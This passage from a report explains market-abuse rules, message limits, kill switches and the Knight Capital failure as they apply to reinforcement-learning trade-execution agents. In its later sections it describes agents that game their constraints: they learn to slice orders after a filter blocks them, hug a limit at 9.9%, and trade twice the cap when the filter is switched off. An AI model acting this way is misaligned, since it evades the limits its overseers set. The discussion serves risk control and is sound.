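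Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522 gives examples for each indicator of manipulation. It describes wash trades as arrangements to buy or sell in which neither ownership nor market risk changes hands, or in which they move only between people acting together. An accidental match doesn't fit the word "arrangements" well. But the regulation also lists improper matched orders, which are orders of very similar size and price entered at nearly the same time by the same party or by colluding parties. Two of a firm's agents reacting to the same signal could easily produce such orders. These indicators warrant investigation but don't prove manipulation. RTS 6 also requires firms to monitor their trading for signs of manipulation.

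Euronext's prevention function is optional, but since April 2021 Eurex has required a firm trading for its own account to use Eurex's function when one algorithm makes both the investment and execution decisions. Eurex announced this requirement in *Mandatory Usage of T7 Self-Match-Prevention (SMP) functionality* (2020) and keeps it in its current rules (Eurex, 2026). According to Eurex's *Self Match Prevention SMP changes Reminder*, the trading system doesn't reject orders that lack the function's identifier, so the firm itself has to make sure it complies.

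This duty doesn't apply to most execution agents. An agent that works a client's order isn't trading for the firm's account, and somebody else has already made the investment decision. Even in proprietary trading, the duty doesn't apply if one model decides to buy and a separately identified agent executes the purchase. Eurex's ban on knowingly entering cross trades still applies to both.

### Agents that keep meeting

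Suppose the broker trains its selling agent and its buying agent separately, but on the same year of market data. Both may learn that trading is cheapest in the same few minutes of the day. If the seller learns to post offers in those minutes and the buyer learns to take them, the two could trade with each other every day. Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal the problem, so the firm would have to run them together in a simulator to find it before live trading.

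Ordinary training does not discourage these trades. The buying agent's score counts the 400 shares as bought, although the firm has gained none. If the venue pays a rebate for posted orders, the trade may also raise the seller's score. The firm should give neither agent credit for self-trades in training, and still use the venue's check in live trading.

Whether the firm can call the matches accidental depends first on who controls the agents. Training them separately doesn't make them unrelated under FINRA's rule. If one desk runs both, FINRA presumes that they are related, and CME would apply its stricter test for algorithms under one team. The case is harder when two independent desks use copies of a policy trained by a central team. The desks may not know each other's orders, but the central team shapes how both agents trade. Neither FINRA nor CME has issued guidance that settles this,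 and a cautious firm would treat the copies as related.

Whether self-trades look incidental also depends on how often they happen. Suppose a firm's agents make 400 trades a day in a busy share, two of them with each other. Those two are 0.5% of the agents' trades and almost nothing in a market with thousands of trades, so they look incidental. In a share that trades only 50 times a day, two self-trades would be 4% of all trades, which is harder to dismiss. If retraining raised the number in the busy share from two to 40, a tenth of the agents' trades would be with each other, and the firm would struggle to call them incidental.

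What staff knew also matters. On the first day after retraining, 40 matches might surprise them. If the firm's reports show the same number each day for a month and nobody acts, the firm knows what its agents will do each morning when it switches them on. CME can infer intent from orders that a firm reasonably should have known would produce a wash result, so the firm can't rely on the agent having no intentions. A volume incentive makes the firm's position worse because the firm then profits from the extra trades. CME says such programmes bring additional scrutiny.

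### One policy, two clients

A broker may use the same policy to buy 200,000 shares for one client and sell 150,000 for another. If the clients are unrelated, a match between their orders isn't a self-trade or a wash trade, but the broker has to know that they are unrelated. CME requires anyone who receives simultaneous buy and sell orders to ask whether the accounts have a common owner. The broker should ask before the agents start, since a policy can't infer ownership from market data.

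The software's design also affects whether a match looks deliberate. If the broker runs a separate copy of the policy for each client, and no copy can see another's order, a match is a coincidence. If one central policy sees both parent orders and chooses both sets of child orders, the broker would find it hard to deny that it knowingly entered matching orders. At Eurex, that could make the match a cross trade, which the broker would have to announce first. The simplest solution is to keep the copies separate and leave any deliberate matching of clients' orders to a process designed for it.

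### What agents learn from cancelled orders

When a venue cancels an order to prevent a self-trade, the order disappears even though it has not traded and the agent did not cancel it. An agent trained in a simulator without self-trade prevention has never encountered this. It may resend the order immediately, and if the venue uses cancel newest and the opposing order is still there, the venue will cancel the new order too. CME also counts each of these cancellations in its messaging programme, with a weight of three, and Eurex includes them in its order-to-trade ratio.

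An agent that keeps learning could learn from the cancellations to avoid the minutes when the other agent is active, which would be harmless. But a self-trade cancellation also reveals that an account with the same identifier has an order on the other side at that price. If two desks share an identifier, their agents therefore get information about each other's orders. This weakens the firm's claim that the desks are independent if their orders later match in an auction, where self-trade prevention doesn't work. The firm can withhold the reason for the cancellation from the agent, although the agent may still learn to guess it.

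Staff, however, should see every prevented match. If the venue stops two agents from trading with each other 40 times, the trade record won't show those attempts. Eurex gives its members a daily report of prevented self-matches, and Uvarov notes that it includes even orders the exchange cancelled before they reached the book. If the number of prevented matches jumps after retraining, the firm should find out why before the agents next enter an auction together.

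## Message limits, throttles, monitoring and kill switches

A faulty algorithm can do serious damage by sending too many orders, even if each one looks ordinary. Firms and venues therefore also need controls that count and monitor the whole stream of messages and can stop it.

### Message limits and execution throttles

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires firms to cap the number of messages they send to order books, counting new orders, modifications and cancellations. The European Commission set no figure, so each firm chooses its own. Suppose the agent buying the 200,000 shares normally sends about four messages a minute, and the broker caps it at 60 a minute. If a fault makes the agent cancel and resend an order 100 times a second, it sends 200 messages a second and reaches the cap in 0.3 seconds.

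The cap covers cancellations, so a system that blocks every message once the cap is reached could leave the agent unable to cancel orders already in the book. Blocking only new orders and modifications is safer. The agent can't cancel more orders than it has open, so letting cancellations through adds few messages.

Article 15 also requires a "repeated automated execution throttle", which counts how many times a strategy has been applied. After a preset number, the trading system shuts off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. A message cap, by contrast, may let the agent resume a minute later.

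RTS 6 doesn't explain what counts as applying an execution strategy. A throttle that counts parent orders will miss a loop inside a single parent order. If the broker counts executed child orders instead, a TWAP schedule that trades once a minute will produce about 510 in a day. A limit of 1,000 per parent order would allow for child orders that fill in several parts and still stop a loop.

ESMA lets a firm omit the throttle if its strategies have no preset repetition or if other controls serve the same purpose, but the firm must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. A learned agent arguably qualifies on the first ground, since its policy chooses each order afresh. A firm would be unwise to rely on that, because a policy that keeps receiving the same faulty input may well keep sending the same order.

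### Venue limits and the order-to-trade ratio

Venues must also limit how many orders each member sends per second, under Article 18 of RTS 7 (reproduced in the FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*). They must publish their throttling policy, including what happens after a member hits the limit, but they don't have to publish the limit itself. The limit applies to the member as a whole, so if a broker runs 40 agents through one membership, one faulty agent could use up the allowance and delay the other 39.

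EU venues must also calculate how much of each member's activity leads to trades. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017) gives two versions of this order-to-trade ratio:

Number ratio = (total number of orders / total number of transactions) − 1

Volume ratio = (total volume of orders / total volume of transactions) − 1

"Orders" here means messages. A new limit order or a cancellation counts as one message, and a modification counts as two because it amounts to a cancellation and a new order. A transaction is an order that trades in whole or in part.

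Suppose the agent sends 1,000 limit orders for 500 shares each, modifies 500 of them once, and cancels 600. The other 400 trade in full, which completes the parent order. The venue counts 1,000 + 1,000 + 600 = 2,600 orders and 400 transactions, so the number ratio is 2,600/400 − 1 = 5.5.

The volume ratio is better for detecting large orders that never trade. If the agent also posts and cancels ten orders for 50,000 shares each, the 20 extra messages raise the number ratio only to 5.55, but their combined volume of a million shares adds 5 to the volume ratio. A member breaks the limit if it exceeds the venue's maximum for either ratio.

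The ratio is a weak check on any one agent. The venue calculates it for each member and instrument, so other clients' trades can hide an agent that cancels almost all its orders. The venue only has to calculate it at the end of the session, which is too late to stop a burst of orders. The ratio also misses a runaway algorithm whose orders all trade, because its ratio is low. Cancellations made with a kill switch don't count, so the ratio gives a firm no reason to hesitate before using one in an emergency.

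### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

About 45 minutes of trading by a malfunctioning router cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the causes to 2003.

The router split parent orders into child orders, much as an execution algorithm does. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

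In July 2012, Knight prepared to join a new NYSE programme for retail orders. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had lost its counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full. The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

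From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the systems couldn't match to a parent order. But the account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

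Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse because the old Power Peg code then ran on those servers too.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It agreed to pay $12 million, according to the SEC announcement quoted in NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The fine was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. Knight also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

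### What would have stopped the router

Over the 45 minutes, the router averaged about 1,500 executions a second, and Knight's combined long and short positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. The estimates in the table use these averages. The pace was probably slower before the engineers removed the new code, so the automatic limits might have taken somewhat longer to act.

| Control | Would it have stopped the failure? | When |
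|---|---|---|
| Second person checks the installation | Yes | Before 1 August |
| Staff treat the emails as alerts | Probably | From 8:01 a.m. |
| Size limit on each child order | No, the average execution was about 100 shares | Never |
| Knight's own 9.5% price limit | No, it didn't cover these orders | Never |
| Child orders checked against the parent order | Yes | At the first surplus order |
| Throttle at 1,000 executions for Power Peg as a whole | Yes | Within a second |
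| Throttle at 1,000 executions for each parent order | Yes | After about two and a half minutes |
| $100 million position limit that blocks new orders | Yes | After about 40 seconds |
| Order-to-trade ratio | No | Never |
| Real-time alert | Only if staff knew how to respond | Minutes, at best |
| Cancelling all open orders | No, the router would have sent more | Never |

The best of these limits is the check against the parent order, which is the cap on the running total that ESMA expects, because nobody has to guess the right number. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it didn't pass this on to the router.

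A position limit would have been cruder but still very effective. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but the limit was not automatically connected to order entry. If it had been, it might have triggered within a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router at about 1.5% of the final position. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $7 million.

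A message cap would have helped only if Knight had applied it narrowly. The router normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so a cap on its total output would have had to be very high. A cap on each parent order could have been a few hundred messages.

A learned agent can fail in the same way without any forgotten code. If a data fault leaves its input for the number of shares left stuck at 50,000, the agent will keep buying. Testing the policy wouldn't reveal this, because the policy is doing what it was trained to do, but the limit on the running total would stop the buying.

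Article 17 of RTS 6, on post-trade controls, requires firms to gather much of the information needed for this limit. A firm must continuously monitor its exposure and reconcile its own logs with the records of venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time if they supply the data that way. If a control triggers, the firm must act, for example by adjusting the algorithm or shutting it down. For derivatives, it must also set maximum long, short and overall positions for its strategies.

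### Two lines of monitoring and a five-second alert

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to watch it and remember the limits themselves. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Article 16 of RTS 6 would rule out most of this. Article 10 would also require Knight to stress test the tool every year at twice its highest message and trading volumes of the past six months, though the load on 1 August may have been higher than that.

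Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and the risk management function, or a separate risk control function, to monitor algorithmic trading in real time. The risk staff must be independent of the trader, must not report to the trader, and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. In ESMA's view, the head of the trading desk isn't independent enough for this role, and an IT department lacks the authority. Venues and supervisors must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its emergency contact arrangements.

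The systems must generate alerts within five seconds of an event, including when the firm's algorithm triggers a venue's circuit breaker. Five seconds is quick for a TWAP schedule that trades once a minute, but slow for a fast algorithm. The faulty algorithm in the SEC's calculation for the Market Access Rule sends 1,000 orders a second, so it could send 5,000 orders worth $30 million before the alert appeared. Knight's router averaged about 7,400 executions every five seconds, adding about $12 million to the firm's positions. If staff had then needed a minute to read the alert and stop the router, the total would have reached about $160 million.

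So alerts can't replace automatic limits on a fast agent. They are more useful against slower problems that no limit catches, but the firm first has to decide what should trigger them. Article 16 refers to "unanticipated" trading, which is easy to define for a TWAP schedule because staff know how many shares it should have bought by noon. A learned agent has no published schedule, so the firm has to derive a normal range from test runs. If 99% of runs have bought between 50,000 and 110,000 shares by noon, an alert outside that range is reasonable. A broker with 300 such orders a day would get about three false alarms at noon, which staff can handle. Checking ten such measures every hour would probably produce more than they could handle, and they might start ignoring the alerts, as Knight's staff ignored the emails.

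### Kill functionality

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. Cancelling orders doesn't stop the program that sends them. If Knight had cancelled every open order at 9:35, its router would have sent more a moment later. Article 14 addresses this by requiring arrangements to shut down the algorithm or the whole trading system. A practical kill switch should cancel orders and shut down the program that sends them, and it should block new orders before cancelling old ones.

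The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm responsible and to the trader, desk or client behind it. Otherwise it would have to stop everything to stop one faulty agent. For a learned agent, the label on each order should include the version. Suppose the broker gives a tenth of its orders to a newly trained policy and the rest to the old one. If both use the same label, staff can't cancel only the new policy's orders.

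Compliance staff don't need their own access to the kill switch, but they must always be able to contact somebody who has it. The firm must have a written policy on using the switch, and must review and test its continuity arrangements every year. RTS 6 doesn't specify when staff should use the switch. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A numeric limit is best for this, such as any trade beyond the size of the parent order, because staff who must first find the cause will usually act too late.

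Article 18 of RTS 7 requires EU venues to act as a backup. A venue must be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks because it can't do so itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a supervisor has suspended trading access. ESMA proposed keeping these provisions in its 2025 recast of RTS 7.

In the United States, NYSE offers its members optional risk controls and kill switches, and in 2026 it extended access to floor brokers. Floor brokers trade on the exchange floor for other firms, sometimes under a member firm's identifier. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026) explains that in 2025 NYSE had stopped floor brokers from setting any controls on trading under a member's identifier, to leave the member solely in charge. Floor brokers and members both asked NYSE to reverse this, because floor brokers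 see the market change in real time and can react quickly. The 2026 change lets members give a floor broker access to the kill switches and all but three of the other controls. The three exceptions restrict trading in particular securities, such as short sales of individual shares. NYSE said it would implement the change by the end of June 2026.

NYSE says these tools supplement a member's own controls and won't necessarily satisfy the Market Access Rule. They also work only at NYSE, and an agent that has learned to look for shares wherever they are available may respond to a block there by sending more orders to other exchanges. This is another reason to have a switch at the firm's own gateway.

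### Stopping an agent in the middle of an order

Article 14 also requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have other ways to manage its open orders and positions. Cancelling an execution agent's small child orders will rarely disturb a busy market, but what the firm does next is more likely to cause trouble.

Suppose the broker's staff stop the agent at 2 p.m., when it has bought 110,000 of the 200,000 shares and the market closes at 5:30. The fund manager still wants the other 90,000, worth €4.5 million, and every ten-cent rise adds €9,000 to the cost. The broker could trade by hand, return the order to the client or use a fallback algorithm. The obvious fallback is a plain TWAP schedule, which would need to buy about 429 shares a minute, not much more than the original 392.

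If staff stop the agent at 5 p.m. with the same number of shares left, finishing the order would mean buying 3,000 shares a minute. A fallback without limits would try to buy at that pace and could push the price up sharply. With a ceiling of twice the normal pace, it would buy about 23,500 shares and leave about 66,500 for another day. The fund manager may not like this, so the broker should agree on it with them beforehand.

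Like the limit on the running total, the fallback should rely on the venue's record of completed trades. It should also wait until the cancellations are confirmed, or the last child orders may trade after the fallback has started. If staff stopped the agent because the whole market was in turmoil, the fallback shouldn't start automatically.

Falling back on the previous version of the policy can be dangerous, as Knight's attempt to go back to old code shows. The old version may be built to take the spread in cents, while the current software supplies it as a percentage of the price. It would still produce orders, and they might look plausible. A firm that plans to revert to an old policy should regularly test it with the current software.

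Hedges make it harder to stop an algorithm safely. Suppose the broker has already sold the 200,000 shares to the fund manager at a fixed price and is using its agent to buy them. Until it has bought them all, it loses money if the share price rises, so it holds €10 million of index futures as partial protection. A second algorithm sells the futures over the day, assuming the agent is buying on schedule. If staff stop only the agent halfway through, the second algorithm will keep selling the futures and leave the broker unprotected on €5 million of shares. Stopping both would keep the remaining hedge in place. The kill switch therefore has to account for which algorithms depend on each other, which Article 12's requirement to trace orders doesn't cover.

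### Switching the agent back on

After an execution throttle triggers, a designated person must re-enable the system. RTS 6 sets no conditions for re-enabling it, though ESMA expects firms to have written procedures for following up such events. A trader with 90,000 shares still to buy is under pressure to restart quickly, so it would be sensible to require the risk control function to agree to the restart.

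The firm should first find the cause and confirm its positions with the venue. If the agent's policy is stochastic, replaying the morning's data may not reproduce the fault unless the firm saved the random numbers used in each choice. If the firm can't find the cause, it has no good reason to restart the agent that day.

Some policies keep a memory of the session so far, which a restart may also erase. The agent then has a half-finished order and no history, a situation it may never have encountered in training. A policy that keeps learning may have learned from the faulty period, so the firm should restore a copy saved before the fault began. If the remedy involves retraining, the result is a new version that needs its own testing and approval.

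Even after the firm has diagnosed the problem, it should restart the agent with lower limits and closer monitoring, perhaps on one small order. In the running example, that probably means leaving the rest of the day's buying to the fallback and trying the agent again the next morning.

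## How a learning-based execution agent works, and how limits are built into it

Reinforcement learning treats a parent order as a series of small decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of the order and the market, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy to maximize the total reward over the order.

The state usually includes the time left, the shares left, the spread, and recent prices and volumes. It may also include the order book imbalance, which Zaznov, Badii and colleagues (2026), in *TT-DAC-PS*, calculate from the shares waiting at the best bid and the best offer:

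Imbalance = (shares bid − shares offered) / (shares bid + shares offered)

A value near 1 means that far more shares are waiting to be bought than sold, which often comes before a price rise.

An action can set an order's size, price and type, but many designs give the agent fewer choices. The agent in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* chooses only its pace, from nine options ranging from a pause to twice its baseline rate. The agent in Tran and Yu (2026), *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?*, instead handles one small order, which it can leave in the queue, post at the best price, post at a slightly better price, cancel, or send across the spread.

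The reward is usually based on implementation shortfall, the difference between the average price paid and the price when the order arrived. If an order to buy Q shares trades qₜ shares at price pₜ in step t, then:

Shortfall per share = (Σ pₜqₜ)/Q − p₀

Here p₀ is the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer when the order arrives. For a sale, the sign is reversed. The reward for one step is −qₜ(pₜ − p₀), so the rewards for a completed order add up to minus its total shortfall. A shortfall of five cents a share on the 200,000 shares would cost €10,000, or 10 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the €10 million order.

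Shares that the agent never buys don't add to this cost, so with this reward alone, the agent would score better in a rising market by not trading. Designers therefore penalise the agent for unbought shares or force it to buy the rest at the deadline.

### One step of the running example

Suppose the price was €50.00 when the order arrived, and at 1 p.m. the agent still has 110,000 shares to buy. Another 1.1 million shares will probably trade before the close, so the baseline rate is 10%. With 4,000 shares trading each minute, the agent could buy 600 in the next minute at one and a half times the baseline rate, or 200 at half the baseline rate. Buyers are bidding for 900 shares at €50.01, and sellers are offering 300 at €50.02 and many more at €50.04. The imbalance is (900 − 300)/(900 + 300) = 0.5.

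If the agent buys 600 shares, it pays €50.03 on average and its reward is −€18. If it buys 200, it pays €50.02 on average and its reward is −€4, but it still has to buy the other 400 later. If the price rises and those shares cost €50.06 each, they add €24 to the trading cost, for a total of €28. If the price falls and they cost €50.01 each, the total is €8.

If a rise and a fall are equally likely, waiting costs €18 on average, the same as buying now. The agent can gain only if something in the state helps predict the price. If an imbalance of 0.5 has usually come before a rise, training will make the larger order more likely in that state. Learning this takes a great many practice orders, because random price moves can hide a difference of a few euros.

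### Why recorded markets mislead

An untrained agent acts almost at random, so developers train it on historical data or in a simulator. The simplest method is to replay a recorded market, but the recorded traders don't react to the agent. Suppose the agent buys all 300 shares offered at €50.02. In a real market, other sellers might then raise their prices, but if somebody offered another 300 shares at €50.02 a second later on the original day, that offer still appears in the replay. An agent trained this way may learn that large orders cost almost nothing extra.

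Tran and Yu replay every order from Nasdaq's public sample days and place the agent's order behind the real ones in the queue. To check the method, they put simulated orders in the queue positions of about 119,000 real ones. In 98.7% of cases, the simulated order began to trade when the real one did. This is good evidence that the queue is realistic, but the other traders don't respond to the agent's orders. Those orders are small, so this matters less than it would for a whole parent order. Replaying a single exchange creates an error in the other direction by making it look too expensive to cross the spread, because the agent can't buy cheaper shares elsewhere.

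*Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* instead adds a formula for the agent's price impact to recorded prices. The impact grows with the square root of the agent's share of the minute's volume, so trading four times as much doubles it, and it fades over time. The formula was fitted to 2022 data on about 400 US stocks, but the experiment kept only the roughly two-thirds of stocks for which the formula explained more than 2% of the variation in one-minute price changes. Such a low threshold isn't unreasonable, since most price changes have other causes, but it leaves a lot of doubt about how the agent's trades affect the price. The excluded stocks are also the ones where impact is hardest to predict.

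Other simulators generate the order book itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) uses one in which the flow of new orders depends on the state of the book. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* includes simulated traders who respond to imbalances. These markets react to the agent, but only in the ways their designers chose, and an agent may learn to exploit a mistake that no real trader would make.

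Agents can also overfit, meaning they learn the quirks of their training data. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) found that overfitting kept many learned methods out of real use, and attributed it to the large number of possible market conditions and the small number of recorded examples. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) adds that an agent trained on one venue's messages can overfit that venue's queue rules and fees.

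### How much learned execution saves

Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns published the first large-scale test of reinforcement learning for execution in 2006, according to *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025). The table compares their results with those of three other recent papers, including *RL-Exec* (2025), which tests an agent that sells Bitcoin.

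| Paper | Test | Baseline | Saving in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Yu | Replay of 1,964 stocks not used in training, 2020–21 | Post and wait; cross at once | 2.42; 6.17 |
| *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* | 4,900 simulated orders worth $21 billion, using 2022 prices | VWAP | 3.10 |
| Borjigin and He | 100 days in a simulated market | VWAP; TWAP | 0.30; 0.65 |
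| *RL-Exec* | Replay of 27 days in February 2020 | TWAP | 2.25 over 30 minutes; 7.59 over one hour; 22.96 over two hours |

None of these savings comes from live trading. The 23 basis points in *RL-Exec* look especially uncertain, because they come from one month of one currency and the agent's results varied more from day to day than the baseline's. Savings of two or three basis points are more plausible and still worthwhile, since three basis points on €1 billion of orders is €300,000.

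Tran and Yu ran the broadest test. Their agent, trained on 2019 data, did about as well on new stocks in 2025–26 as an agent that had trained on those stocks. A broker could therefore use one policy for thousands of stocks, although a flaw in it would then affect all of them. None of the versions they tried performed well when spreads were outside the range in its training data. This will matter to US brokers if repeal of the trade-through rule makes spreads of zero or less more common.

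### Four ways to build in a limit

Developers can try to teach an agent to stay within a limit or make it impossible for the agent to exceed it. A limit is independent of the trader only if it holds no matter what the agent's policy proposes and the trader cannot change it alone.

| Method | Does it guarantee compliance? | Is it independent of the trader? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | No | No |
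| Constrained objective with a multiplier | No | No |
| Masking forbidden actions | Yes, if the rule and its data are correct | Only if risk staff control the limit and the trader can't bypass it |
| External filter | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if risk staff control it |

**Penalties.** A penalty reduces the agent's reward for each breach, but the agent may still break a limit when it gains more than it loses. Borjigin and He subtract half a cent for each share above a volume cap. In the running example, exceeding the cap by 200 shares would bring a penalty of one euro. If buying those shares now saves two cents each, the agent saves four euros, which outweighs the penalty. In their simulation, an agent trained with penalties alone broke its volume or price limits 1.7 times a day on average, and reached 15.3% of a minute's volume under a 10% cap. A larger penalty would make breaches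 rarer but couldn't rule them out.

**Constrained objectives.** Here training adjusts the penalty itself. The designer chooses an allowance d for the expected amount of rule-breaking C, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward R that stays within it. To do this, it maximises:

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The multiplier λ rises when breaches exceed the allowance and falls when they are below it, so the designer no longer has to guess the right penalty. However, the constraint applies to an average. An agent held only to an average participation rate of 10% can trade at 5% for nine minutes and at 55% in the tenth. Allowing no breaches of a per-minute cap is stricter, but training usually meets the constraint only approximately, and only in simulated markets.

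**Masking.** A mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If the baseline rate is 8% and the cap is 10%, the mask removes every pace above 1.25 times the baseline. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) says that trading researchers use masks inconsistently, often applying them when the agent acts but not when training calculates the value of later actions. The value of waiting may then be calculated as if the agent could buy faster before the close than the mask allows, and the agent may learn to wait too long.

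If the agent's output is a continuous number, the developer can build the limit into the formula that converts it into shares. Zaznov and colleagues multiply an output between 0 and 1 by 1% of the parent order. In the running example, this would limit each order to 2,000 shares, which is still about half a normal minute's trading. At the last step, however, their agent must trade everything left, so the cap would fail when the agent was furthest behind. If 30,000 shares were left, it would send an order for all of them.

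*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* recommends hard controls on credit, price and order completion. When trading volume is low, however, guaranteeing completion conflicts with a volume cap.

**External filters.** A filter checks each order after the agent has chosen it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this a shield and says it can reject an unsafe action or change it into a safe one. The shield that Borjigin and He built reduces orders above the volume cap and moves prices back into the allowed range. Their shielded agent never broke a limit in 100 simulated days, and its trading peaked at 9.8% of a minute's volume. Its trading cost was 0.10 basis points higher than that of the agent with penalties alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

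Even this guarantee depends on the data, because a live filter has to estimate how much will trade in the coming minute. If it uses the last minute's volume of 4,000 shares as its estimate, a 10% cap allows the agent to trade 400. If other traders then trade only 1,000, the agent accounts for 400 of the 1,400 shares traded, or 29%.

A filter is easier to keep independent than a mask because it can run outside the agent's code, and risk staff can change its limits without retraining the agent. A mask can satisfy ESMA's preference for limits that are hard-coded in the algorithm, but the trading desk's developers may rewrite it with every new version of the agent. A firm that uses a mask should still have a separate check after it.

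Whether the filter rejects or changes orders also matters legally. RTS 6 requires controls that block or cancel orders. A filter that cuts an order from 600 shares to 400 sets the quantity, so it arguably counts as algorithmic trading under the EU definition and needs the same testing and approval as the agent. The safest approach is to treat a filter that resizes orders as part of the algorithm and follow it with a check that can only reject orders.

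### How the agent and the filter affect each other

If developers train an agent without the filter and then add the filter for live trading, the agent faces situations it never saw in training. For example, if the filter rejects an order, a minute later the agent has just as many shares left but less time to trade them. It may keep proposing the same order.

A resizing filter causes fewer interruptions, but it can still disrupt the agent's plan. Suppose the filter allows 400 shares a minute and the agent still has 6,000 to buy in the last ten minutes. It can buy only 4,000. An agent that had learned about the cap would have started at least five minutes earlier. *Optimal trading* (2021) describes a similar problem in conventional algorithms. Letting the algorithm calculate a forbidden trading rate and then cutting it to the limit can badly affect the trading, so the paper builds the limits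 into the calculation instead.

Developers should therefore include the filter in the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also advises that the agent learn from the order that was executed, not only the one it proposed. Suppose the agent in the earlier example proposes an order for 600 shares and the filter cuts it to 400. Those 400 shares cost €10 more than they would have at the arrival price. If training records that €10 as the cost of a 600-share order, the large order looks much cheaper than its real cost of €18. The agent will then tend to propose more large orders, and will send them if the filter ever fails.

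Training with the filter doesn't necessarily make the policy safe without it. Borjigin and He penalised their agent for proposing forbidden orders, even though the filter blocked them. When they switched the filter off during one test, the agent soon traded about 20% of a minute's volume, twice the cap. A firm that wants to know how its agent would behave without the filter has to examine the proposed orders, because the executed ones will look compliant whether or not the policy is safe.

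An agent trained with a filter may also learn to trade just inside the limit, since any unused allowance is a missed opportunity. This leaves so little margin that a small error in the volume data can cause a breach. It also makes the filter less useful as a warning, because an agent that always stays at 9.9% never triggers a 10% limit.

A firm can restore the margin by training the agent with a tighter limit than the one that blocks its live orders. In simulations by Borjigin and He, tightening the cap from 20% to 10% added only about 0.15 basis points to the cost, or €150 on the €10 million order. Tightening it to 5% added another 1.35 basis points. On these figures, an agent could train with a 10% cap and trade live with a hard block at 20% for little extra cost, though the right limits will differ in a real market.

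Training can also teach an agent to break ESMA's ban on slicing blocked orders. Suppose the filter rejects orders above 5,000 shares. In training, the agent tries to buy 8,000, is rejected, and then buys 4,000 twice. The split orders earn a better reward than the rejected one, so the agent learns to slice orders after a hard block. The simulator should pause the agent after a rejection, as the live system should, so that slicing brings no immediate benefit.

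A resizing filter can break the same rule by itself. If it cuts the 8,000 shares to 5,000 and lets the agent send the other 3,000 a moment later, the firm's own software has sliced an order that should have been blocked. Resizing is therefore better suited to limits on the pace of trading, where the purpose is to make the agent wait. If a mask prevents the agent from proposing more than 5,000 shares, there is no blocked order to slice, and the agent is just dividing the parent order as usual, within the limits on the parent order and the running total.

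### How widely firms use these agents

The best official evidence is still AFM's 2022 survey of Dutch high-frequency firms, which found machine learning used to predict prices but found no reinforcement learning. Between 80% and 100% of the firms' algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component, often with hundreds or thousands of inputs. The survey provides little information about the agents that brokers offer to clients, and there doesn't appear to be a later public count.

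Some banks have promoted execution systems based on reinforcement learning, including JPMorgan's LOXM, which became public in 2017, and Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden, launched in 2020. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the learned part of such a system controls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that evidence of real use should document this, the system's safeguards, and how the firm measured its effects. The survey found few systems in any industry that met this standard, because many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. In the qualifying systems, reinforcement learning controlled one narrow component and conventional software did the rest.

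Some employees of financial firms research learning-based execution agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimum Order Execution* (Zakaria, Krauss and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include BlackRock employees, reports that its agent beat VWAP and TWAP in the US market. Other authors cited above work at Bank of America and Intesa Sanpaolo, but none of this shows that these firms use the agents.

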